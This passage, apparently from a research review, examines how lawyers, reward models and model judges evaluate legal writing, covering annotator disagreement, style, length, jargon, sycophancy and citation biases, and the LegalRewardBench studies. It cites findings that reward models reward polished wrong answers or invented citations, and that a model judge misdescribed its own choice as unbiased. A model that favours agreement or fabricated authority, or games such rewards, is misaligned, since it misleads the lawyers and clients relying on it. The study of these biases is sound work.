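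Unexpectedly, lawyers with twenty years or more in practice favoured the higher level only 56% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with four to seven years. Perhaps the senior lawyers were harder to impress with thoroughness or wanted something different from a memo. The study can't show which explanation is right, and the groups were small.

### Does JudgmentBench test factual error?

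Accuracy is not one of the six qualities in the profile. The closest is precision, which the prompt defines as engaging with exact wording instead of paraphrasing. A memo can quote a clause exactly and still get its effect wrong. The researchers inserted no errors and had no independent count of the model's own errors. An intermediate memo may well be shorter and shallower than an excellent one but no less accurate.

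It might even be more accurate. The rubrics subtract points for hallucinations, irrelevant material and other shortcomings. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 apply them, the average deduction rose from 1.9 points for intermediate texts to 2.3 for good texts and 3.0 for excellent ones. Points for content also rose, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, so the net scores were nearly the same, at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores came much closer to the intended order.

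A longer text has more room for mistakes, so a grader who counts mistakes may mark down a memo that a lawyer prefers for its thoroughness. A low correlation with the intended order would then count in the rubric's favour. This is only a possibility, because the deductions cover padding as well as falsehood, lawyers did not verify them, and removing the human graders' deductions had little effect on their rankings.

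The human rubric scores probably failed because the rubrics did little to distinguish the texts. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, the lawyers gave the same points to texts from different levels. A different set of rubrics might have done better. Yang and colleagues also point out that a rubric, unlike a bare preference, leaves a record that others can audit criterion by criterion. Certification requires that kind of record, whichever method ranks memos better.

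JudgmentBench suggests that a firm can find out which of two systems writes the fuller and more considered memo by asking a dozen or more lawyers to choose, and that it can trust the majority more than the lawyers' rubric scores. The study does not estimate how often those lawyers would notice that a memo cites a case that doesn't exist.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers who lack an answer key often use agreement between annotators instead, but legal annotators do not agree much. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, showed two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments. In each pair, two different language models had argued the same side of the same case. The graduates chose the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge, and they agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1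 for perfect agreement, was 0.116.

The cases were deliberately hard, since each came from an appeal in which at least one judge had dissented. Persuasiveness is also partly a matter of taste. But a more mechanical task went no better. Two research assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 of the texts and agreed on the number for only one text, apparently because one assistant divided arguments more finely.

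Pairs of lawyers in JudgmentBench agreed at a similar rate, favouring the same quality level in 55.3% of cases, though the two were usually reading different versions of the texts. If each lawyer had picked the higher level 66.9% of the time independently of the others, they would have agreed 55.7% of the time. One lawyer's choice therefore barely helped predict another's, beyond the general lean toward the higher level.

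Law schools have known for decades that graders disagree about the same answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. For a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script using a model solution. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by 6.5 points on average, on a scale that goes up to 18.

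Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Under German examination law, an examiner may not mark an answer wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons, even when the model solution reaches a different conclusion. Lawyers can also reasonably disagree about whether a precedent applies, but the question of whether a case such as *Varghese* exists has only one right answer. An average over both kinds of question hides how well annotators do on the second kind.

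High agreement wouldn't show that annotators see errors either. In the worked example, two annotators who never notice a false authority and choose the polished draft 80% of the time agree with each other in 68% of comparisons, but each picks the accurate draft in only 20%. Two who notice the false authority 60% of the time each pick the accurate draft in 68% of comparisons but agree in only 56%, so selecting annotators for consistency would favor the less accurate pair.

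The same caution applies to the reliability of 0.96. Nagl reports that grades rise with an answer's length, its legal jargon, and even the legibility of its handwriting. If 17 professors share those preferences, their average mark will be very stable even though they are still rewarding jargon.

### Time and access to sources

Legal training helps with some errors far more than with others. A lawyer may recognise a misstated rule from memory. But the false citation for *Varghese* is to volume 925 of its series, which is too much case law to memorise, so an annotator has to search a database to detect the fabrication. The annotator has to read the decision to detect a misrepresented authority such as *Rimstat*, and needs a service that tracks how courts have treated a case to find out that a later court has overruled it.

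Each of these checks takes time that preference studies rarely allow. Yang and colleagues asked their lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, even if a very precise answer seemed to need longer. They supplied the reference documents but let the lawyers skim or search the long ones. They also ruled out ties, asking for a choice "even if it feels like a coin toss".

The lawyers worked much faster than the limit. At the median pace, a set of three comparisons takes less than six minutes. In half of the comparisons, one text was at least about 600 words longer than the other, and reading those extra words alone takes over two minutes at an ordinary speed.

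These instructions suit a study of overall quality, and checking citations could have roughly doubled the cost of the lawyers' time. Ten extra minutes on each of the 1,530 comparisons would have added 255 hours. The lawyers spent about 242 hours on the entire study, including the rubrics, and Yang and colleagues valued that time at $48,500. Checking citations would add even more hours for a developer who collects many thousands of comparisons to train a reward model.

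Giving annotators the relevant law may not be enough for them to spot legal errors. Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law*, tested four question-answering systems on 27 questions. Two graduate students with Vietnamese legal training saw the relevant statutes next to the answers. They rated each answer from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for legal correctness, factual grounding and completeness, and separately ranked the four systems' answers from best to worst. The system with the best average correctness score (2.78) ranked last, and the system with the worst (3.07) ranked first.

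This result suggests that people can check an answer against the statute, find it more correct and still prefer another, but it is fragile. The differences are small, and the order of the systems on correctness is the exact reverse of their order in the ranking, which would also happen if the students had read the rating scale backwards. That explanation fits another of the paper's results, in which an automatic check of whether the retrieved passages supported each answer gave higher scores to answers that the students had rated as less well grounded.

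A direct measurement of d would be fairly simple to design. Verma has already corrupted real citations in known ways to test language models as checkers. Researchers could show annotators pairs of drafts that differ only in one such error, give half the annotators a legal database and enough time to use it, and count how often each group chooses the correct draft. They could then repeat the test with the correct draft made plainer and shorter, to measure how large a difference in polish it takes to cancel the effect of noticing the error.

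## Do reward models favour style over correctness?

Researchers have run similar experiments on reward models, mostly with questions outside law. A preference for longer or better-formatted answers doesn't prove that a model favours style over correctness, because those answers are often more accurate too. Researchers can separate the two by varying the style while keeping the content fixed, or by pairing a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one.

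### Easy, normal and hard pairs

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines the two designs. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong answers for most of the test, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the better writer. For factual questions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert an error into an answer, and human annotators confirmed that the original was right and the altered version wrong. For mathematics and programming, they sampled many answers and used answer keys and software tests to find a right one and a wrong one.

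Each answer appears in three styles: a short summary, a detailed plain text, and the same detailed text with headings, lists and bold type. This gives nine pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one. In the three "normal" pairings, both answers have the same style. In the three "easy" pairings, the correct answer is more detailed or has more formatting, and in the three "hard" pairings, the wrong answer does. A reward model that responded only to correctness would score equally well on all nine pairings.

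One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model gave a correct one-sentence answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" then raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a 54% probability that the longer wrong answer is preferred to the correct one. Legal errors can also come down to a single word, such as "void" for "voidable" or "affirmed" for "reversed".

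The table gives the accuracy of four reward models when RM-Bench came out in October 2024.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of nearly 40 models, yet it did worse than guessing on hard pairs, where style favoured the wrong answer. Its log-odds of choosing the correct answer were 2.09 when style favoured that answer, 1.08 when the styles matched, and −0.14 on hard pairs. Style therefore raised the log-odds by about 1.0 or lowered them by about 1.2, roughly as much as correctness contributed when the styles matched. On hard pairs, the model chose the correct answer only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in programming.

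SOLAR had the best score of the top twenty on hard pairs, but it did worse on easy pairs than on hard ones. It apparently favours plainer answers, which is also a bias.

Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety questions, where the wrong answer might contain dangerous instructions. In mathematics and programming, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

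Newer reward models are harder to mislead. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had ranked, rewrote the worse answer to add one stylistic feature, removed that feature from the better answer, and counted how many of a model's correct choices became wrong. Attractive formatting reversed 46.8% of correct choices for a later version of the Skywork model in the table, and 20.4% for its successor of the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger and cleaner preference data.

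However, ordinary training still produces reward models that score much like those of 2024. Zhou and colleagues trained two small ones for comparison, without correcting for style, and these models averaged 69.8% and 67.3% across all RM-Bench pairs. The leading model in 2024 averaged 70.1%.

### Jargon and vagueness

Legal drafting encourages technical vocabulary and broad, cautious generalities, which RM-Bench doesn't test separately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested both, along with length, list structure and sycophancy (agreeing with the user). For each feature, the researchers used 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair.

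Reward models favoured the version with the added feature in more than 60% of pairs overall, and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%, but the version with more jargon only 47.5%.

People chose the jargon far less often, in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with them in more than half of the pairs. If the two had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed in about 49%, so the human choice did not help predict the reward model's. The people were online workers, and the questions were everyday ones. Their choices show that ordinary readers dislike needless terminology, but a judge reading a brief may want the technical term.

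To test for a bias towards vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace a few specific claims with many general ones. Reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings again differed from human judgements in more than half of the pairs. The researchers made those judgements themselves because the questions concerned research on language processing. They suggest that vague statements may be penalised less often in training data because they are harder to disprove.

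That explanation is worrying for legal text. A draft of the Mata paragraph could state that courts "have recognised a range of circumstances in which insolvency may affect limitation periods". This is hard to prove wrong, and almost any bankruptcy case could be cited for it. A draft that cites a specific page for a specific rule is easier to refute and far more useful to the court. If a reward model scores the vague draft higher, it discourages statements that can be checked.

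Some of these preferences were weak in the training data, and the reward models apparently made them much stronger. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. In the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

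### Length, confidence and agreement

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) held correctness fixed to isolate the effect of length. For each school mathematics problem, they used a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often.

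None of the five reward models passed this test. The oldest favoured the wordy correct answers, although it could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar. Several newer ones too often chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. An overcorrected reward model could penalise a legal memo for the paragraph that deals with an exception.

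To test the effect of expressed confidence, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models scored the one without the hedge higher. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. A hedge adds nothing to a correct answer in mathematics, but a legal answer may need one to be correct. If the appeals courts disagree on a question, an unqualified statement of the rule is false. The UK lawyer who hedged about which traffic statute the client meant would probably have lost points too.

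Reward models also favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The reward models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The request in the Mata example contains such a suggestion, since it asks for authority that the bankruptcy stay suspends the time limit. A brief should argue the client's side, so agreement alone isn't a fault. But a reward model that favours agreement is less likely to prefer a draft reporting that no such authority exists.

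### The pull of a citation

Authority bias is the tendency to favour an answer because it cites sources, whether or not they support it. People have this bias too. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants read chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations.

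*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in public votes on chatbots that search the web. The researchers added citation counts to a Bradley-Terry model and had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. A one-unit increase in either kind, on the normalised scale, would turn an even match into a win rate of about 57%. This is a correlation, so something else about the heavily cited answers may explain the votes.

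Experts with access to the sources do better. According to *SciArena* (2025), researchers who compared answers to scientific questions clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that researchers slightly preferred fewer citations drawn from a wider range of sources. In a set of 169 comparisons, a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points.

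Hou and colleagues gave the same answers, without the sources, to four language models acting as judges and found no comparable penalty for mismatches. Scrambled titles and false publication years did reduce the judges' preference for an answer, by 6 to 20 points. But a wrong year in the past reduced it more than a year in the future, which is obviously impossible. Swapping web addresses between references, so that titles led to the wrong pages, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points. The *Tinch* citation has a similar error, because its Westlaw number belongs to another case. A completely invented citation in perfect form contains even less for such a judge to detect.

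*Justice or Prejudice? (2024)* tested model judges for authority bias by adding book citations, web references and quotations from famous people to answers. *OffsetBias (2024)* sorted the failures of model judges into six types of bias. JudgeBiasBench, the test by Zhou and colleagues, covers twelve types and tests 18 judges, seven of which are reward models. The table shows how many correct choices became wrong after the rewriting.

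| Judge | Citations added | Confident tone | Attractive formatting | Greater length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 6.3% | 20.4% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 6.3% | 20.7% | 35.2% | 38.2% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 12.4% | 28.1% | 50.2% | 21.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.9% | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 35.3% | 41.1% | 66.0% |

The first two reward models were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but the second switched to the wrong answer twice as often across all the biases tested. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of how well a reward model resists the influence of style.

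The low figures for citations may understate how much citations mislead judges. Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the better answer, which probably removed the most misleading citations. The original answers also differed in general quality, so a judge could often choose correctly without assessing the added reference.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, using questions that have a common false answer. They added invented studies and institutions to the false answers and left the correct ones plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, barely better than guessing. In another test with questions from the same source, the false answers instead had a confident tone and the correct ones a hesitant tone. Claude scored 99.0% and Gemma 92.8%.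 The invented citations probably caused most of the difference, though some of the errors might have happened without them.

### Three kinds of repair

The simplest repair is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

adjusted score = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The developer chooses λ. One experiment with Skywork-Reward-V2 used λ = 4, which lowers an answer's score by 4 points for every additional 100 tokens. On the pairs that Zhou and colleagues used, this reward model scored the better answer about 9 points higher on average. The better answer would lose that lead if it were about 230 tokens longer than the other, which is roughly the length of one paragraph on an exception to a rule.

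A second repair is to train the reward model on counterfactual pairs, in which the losing answer has the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (about 23 points) and jargon (17 points), the two features of most concern in legal drafts. It rose by about 4 points each for structure and sycophancy, though changes that small could be due to chance.

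Zhou and colleagues obtained larger gains with a similar method. The share of correct choices reversed by adding a stylistic feature fell from 33.3% to 12.2% for one reward model and from 31.2% to 9.3% for another. But both models became more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, at 80.5% against 75.5% and 83.7% against 77.2%. An irrelevant feature shouldn't make the better answer easier to identify. The models may have learned to treat the feature as a sign of the worse answer, since it had usually belonged to a losing answer in training. A reward model that learned to treat citations this way would be useless for judging briefs.

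The third repair changes how a finished reward model computes its score. Fein and colleagues collected the model's internal states for answers with and without a feature, such as a hedge. The difference between the two averages gives a direction **p**, scaled to length 1, that represents the feature. The correction removes that direction from the internal state **h** before the model computes a score:

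**h**′ = **h** − α(**p** · **h**)**p**

Setting α = 1 removes the component completely. The correction reduced the length and confidence biases, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point. It also made hedging more useful, because reward models then tended to favour direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they got wrong. But the method failed on sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks.

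The instructions given to a language model acting as a judge can also warn it about authority bias. When Yin and colleagues added such a warning, Claude's accuracy on invented citations rose from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Asking Claude to review its first decision worked less well, correcting only 28 of 106 errors. Claude often identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still described its choice as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

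The warning works in this test because only the false answers have added citations, so ignoring citations always helps. In a real brief, the judge would have to tell a genuine citation from an invented one, and a warning doesn't supply that knowledge.

### When a repair moves the bias

Removing one bias can encourage another, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They tuned a small Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2 at three penalty strengths, repeating each run four times.

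| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Tuning without the penalty caused none of these problems. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the penalty worked.

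Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedges make answers longer and reward models already favour confidence, so a length penalty further trains the policy to drop them. Some of the lost accuracy might also come directly from shorter answers, which leave less room to work through a question. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems.

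More generally, they prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or lowers true quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the test set the same and changes only the starting policy. The test results are identical, but tuning leads to different outcomes.

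A developer can tell these outcomes apart only by comparing what the policy writes when tuned with and without the repair. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together. They surveyed 30 published works on debiasing, and none reported enough to show that one bias had been removed without another growing. For a legal model, developers should also track how many authorities each draft cites and what share of them exist, because a policy that is no longer rewarded for length or formatting might add citations.

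### Style that belongs in a legal document

All these repairs require someone to decide which features are irrelevant. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the request and the other features are fixed. Whether a feature is spurious can depend on the type of document. Numbered headings may be decoration in a three-sentence email to a client, but in a long contract they let clause 14 refer to clause 6.2.

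Defined terms are a clearer case, because if a contract defines "Goods" and later uses "products", a court may have to decide whether the parties meant something different. Repeating "Goods" looks clumsy, and a reward model that favours variety would score it lower, but the repetition keeps the contract accurate. Some jargon also has legal effect. If two borrowers are "jointly and severally" liable, the lender can claim the whole debt from either of them. A rewrite that says they are "both responsible" may lose that meaning. The method of Bharadwaj and colleagues adds or removes jargon and is meant to leave the content unchanged, so a lawyer would need to check each pair of legal texts it produces.

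Other features only suggest expertise. "Hereinbefore" usually adds nothing to "above", and six citations for an undisputed rule may be little more useful than one. Confident wording is appropriate in a brief when the authority is settled, but misleading when it isn't.

A reward model should prefer a full citation with a pinpoint to a vague mention of "Eleventh Circuit precedent", but a well-formed citation can be invented, as *Varghese* was. Training pairs could match a draft citing a real case with one citing an invented case in equally good form. The reward model then couldn't use form to predict which draft was preferred, though it still couldn't look up the case.

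## How well do reward models judge legal text?

Two benchmarks, both named LegalRewardBench, test reward models on legal answers. Huang and colleagues built the Chinese one and had people check its preferences. Franzone and colleagues built the Victorian one, which covers Australian criminal law, and relied on language models for the labels. It mainly tests whether a judge model can distinguish cases where a model should answer from cases where it should abstain. Neither benchmark scores fabricated citations separately.

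### Building the Chinese benchmark

The Chinese benchmark has 1,331 pairs from 41 tasks at five levels. The tasks include reciting a statute (knowledge), extracting a timeline from a case (understanding), identifying the disputed issues (analysis), predicting a prison sentence (decision), and drafting indictments and defence pleadings (writing). About 30 language models wrote the answers, so the errors are ones that models actually make.

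Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question from its reference answer. Huang and colleagues used fixed rules to score the answers to three of the tasks. In sentence prediction, for example, an answer starts with 100 points and loses one for each month it differs from the reference. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the answers to the other 38 tasks, which supply 86% of the pairs. They then paired two answers only if the preferred one scored at least 10% higher than the other and ranked in the top half for its question.

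Five master's students in law checked the pairs, with one student per pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the student agreed with the automatic preference. The checking took 560 hours, or at most 25 minutes for each pair in the final set.

In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed on about 79%. Agreement was 96% on writing and 65% on analysis. The samples are small, and for writing tasks the students could read Gemini's reasons for its scores, which probably made them agree more often.

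The filtering may also have made the test easier for language models. People agreed with the automatic preferences about 80% of the time, so the researchers probably discarded around one pair in five. Some of those may have been pairs in which a student noticed an error that Gemini had missed, and a test of whether a model can stand in for a lawyer needs such pairs.

### Which judges do best

Huang and colleagues tested 38 judges. They showed each pair of answers to the generative judges twice, swapping the order the second time. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 38.

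| Judge | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.83% | 81.36% | 87.00% | 87.50% | 82.66% | 86.85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.97% | 78.73% | 88.06% | 72.97% | 81.85% | 83.66% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM (trained to write judgements) | 78.43% | 73.46% | 83.16% | 76.52% | 75.81% | 78.25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (trained to output a score) | 77.12% | 70.61% | 84.08% | 79.73% | 72.58% | 78.14% |
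| Qwen3-8B (general model) | 76.47% | 68.86% | 79.97% | 76.86% | 70.56% | 75.69% |
| LegalOne-8B (legal model) | 83.50% | 65.79% | 80.11% | 73.82% | 54.84% | 74.68% |

Opus 4.7 had the highest overall accuracy, and no trained reward model came within eight points of it. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because good legal preference data is scarce and general preferences transfer poorly to law. Size is another possible explanation, since none of the trained reward models had more than about 8 billion parameters. The Skywork model scored 2.5 points higher than the general Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, so general reward training may help a little.

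LegalOne beat Qwen3-8B by 7 points on legal knowledge but did little better than guessing when judging legal writing. The writing results are less certain than the others because they rest on only 124 pairs. For Opus, the margin of error is about 7 points either way.

Some judges may have done better because they favored longer answers. The preferred answers were a third longer than the rejected ones on average, and nearly twice as long on decision tasks. The prompt for general models includes an instruction to ignore length, but models that only output a score get no such instruction. Huang and colleagues don't report how well a judge would do by always picking the longer answer, so the effect of length is hard to estimate.

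### Reference answers, rubrics and legal training

Giving the judge the reference answer helped more than anything else in the study. Opus's score rose from 86.85% to 91.81%. The much smaller Qwen3-14B's score rose from 77.84% to 86.14%, nearly the score Opus got without the reference.

Opus gained almost 9 points on understanding tasks and about as much on decision tasks, where it rose from 87.50% to 96.11%. In nearly half of the decision pairs, the task is to give a prison sentence, and the preferred answer is by definition the one closer to the reference. If a judge model knows that the reference is 16 months, for example, it only has to calculate which answer is closer to 16.

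On writing tasks, a reference answer helped some judges and hurt others. Opus gained about 3 points, but GPT-4o fell from 68.55% to 65.32% and Kimi K2.5 from 71.77% to 66.53%. Those losses amount to only four to seven pairs, but a real effect is plausible because there are many acceptable ways to write an indictment, and a judge given one example may mark down a sound draft for differing from it.

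The larger problem is that reference answers exist for exam questions and decided cases but not for new work. A lawyer who already had a correct answer to the Mata request would have little need for another draft.

Rubrics written by the judges themselves were no substitute for ones written by human experts. When each judge wrote a rubric and then applied it, Opus fell slightly to 85.99%, GPT-4o rose by about a point, and Kimi K2.5 dropped to 71.83% overall and 53.23% on writing. Huang and colleagues suspect that these rubrics were too general, listing clarity and completeness as criteria where a human expert would have named the rule that the answer needed to state.

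They also trained two base models as judges, using two training methods, on about 39,000 legal preference pairs, most of them from exam material. For each question, GPT-5.2 scored six answers against the reference, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.69% | 65.78% |
| No training, with reference answer | 82.26% | 71.11% |
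| Trained to output a score | 72.95% | 72.58% |
| Trained to write judgements | 78.96% | 70.81% |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3 points in one form and lowered it by almost 3 points in the other. The older Qwen2.5-7B gained 5 to 7 points but still scored below the untrained Qwen3-8B. More data didn't reliably help, since a scoring model built on Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with 6,000 pairs (73.03%) than with all 39,000. Pairing the best answer with the worst may partly explain these results, because it gives the model few pairs of similar quality to learn from.

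### Choosing one answer from four

Huang and colleagues also tested whether judges that score higher on their benchmark choose better among new answers. They took 50 questions from each of two other Chinese legal benchmarks and used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write four answers to each question. Each of ten judges then selected one answer per question as the best.

The judges ranked almost exactly the same on this task as on the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.976, which is good evidence that pairwise accuracy measures a useful ability. But the best judge, Opus 4.5, raised the average score only from 51.0 to 54.3. An older Skywork model chose answers that averaged 50.9, so a user would have done as well with a single answer and no judge.

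Part of the limit comes from the answers, since even a perfect judge can't choose a correct answer if all four are wrong. The study doesn't report how well a perfect judge would have done. Whether the judge or the writer is at fault, a law firm would still get chosen answers that are only slightly better than the average one.

### When the right answer is to abstain

In the Victorian benchmark, models answer questions from passages that may not contain the answer. Franzone and colleagues started with 100 expert-written questions on the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, a guide for judges on directing juries. Four language models answered each question from six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the passage with the answer. The researchers removed that passage and others on the same topic from the other three sets, so the models should have abstained.

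One question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to the passage, the court may excuse a juror who can't consider the case impartially. The preferred response is that the judge doesn't have to, because the passage describes a power, not a duty. The rejected response is that the context doesn't contain enough information to answer.

Of the 1,220 pairs, 957 are about whether to answer at all, and only 56 are about whether the legal conclusion is correct. The test set contains four of those 56. A judge could get all four wrong and lose less than 3 points, so a high score is evidence that it can judge abstention but almost no evidence that it can judge legal correctness.

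The labels came from the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and no lawyer validated them. When three other models labelled the same answers, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. The models had expert-written reference answers, but they could still misread Victorian law in the same way. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models can't replace checks by legal experts.

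Ordinary reward models can be very bad at rewarding abstention. Franzone and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on a similar benchmark of general questions. When the evidence was missing, the model scored a refusal higher than an unsupported answer only 2% of the time. Tuning a policy against such scores would encourage it to invent an answer whenever it couldn't find one.

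More legal training may not fix this. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, trained two Qwen3 models further on legal text and tested them on Korean fire-safety rules. After the training, both models were more accurate when given every provision they needed, but less likely to choose "cannot be determined" when a necessary provision was missing.

### Balancing the lengths

Refusals are much shorter than answers, which creates a problem for both training and testing. When the passages contained the answer, the preferred answer averaged 94 tokens and the refusal 11. When they didn't, the preferred refusal averaged 12 tokens and the unsupported answer 104.

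Franzone and colleagues mostly used ordinary language models as judges, scoring each response by the probability the model assigns to its words. The usual score is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. These are never positive, so longer responses almost always score lower. If every token had a log-probability of −0.5, an 11-token refusal would score −5.5 and a 94-token answer −47, regardless of the evidence. On the Victorian benchmark they used the average per token instead, but DPO training still uses the sum.

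They therefore rewrote the short responses to be closer in length to the long ones, then trained Ministral-8B with DPO on different sets of pairs.

| Training data | Accuracy on the Victorian benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General pairs | 67.6% |
| General pairs and original legal pairs | 66.0% |
| General pairs and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

Adding the original legal pairs to the general ones brought no improvement, while adding the balanced pairs brought a gain of 17 points. Length clearly matters, but the rewriting changed more than length. When the rejected response was an unnecessary refusal, Ministral replaced it with a confident answer written without the passages. When the preferred response was a refusal, Ministral expanded it to two or three sentences.

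In the rewritten pairs, refusals therefore appear almost only as preferred responses. A judge that always chose the refusal would get those pairs right without looking at the evidence, and the test pairs were rewritten in the same way as the training pairs. The tuned model doesn't seem to have relied entirely on this shortcut. On the general benchmark, where unnecessary refusals remained, it chose the answer over the refusal 93% of the time. When the evidence was missing, it chose the refusal 78% of the time, up from 30% before tuning.

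### What an average conceals: US housing law

Franzone and colleagues then tested Ministral on yes-or-no questions about US state housing law, giving it the relevant statute each time. To be right, the model had to prefer the correct conclusion to its opposite. Before tuning, it almost always preferred "yes", so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 0.3% of those whose answer was "no". After tuning, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions.

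Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of questions, as these calculations from the four figures show.

| Share of questions whose answer is "yes" | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 73% |

On a test where most of the correct answers are "yes", the untuned model would score very well and tuning would appear to make it much worse. But a "yes" from the untuned model gives a tenant or landlord no information about the statute, while a "yes" from the tuned model is weak evidence. If the questions were evenly split between "yes" and "no", about 30% of the tuned model's "yes" answers and 35% of its "no" answers would be wrong.

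The paper's main result is a rise from 54.2% to 70.4% on 500 questions. No single mix of questions produces both totals from the separate figures, so the breakdown probably comes from a different sample. The improvement also depended on the model, with two larger Qwen models gaining less than 3 points on the housing questions. On 117 US bar exam questions, Ministral rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

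### Model graders against legal examiners

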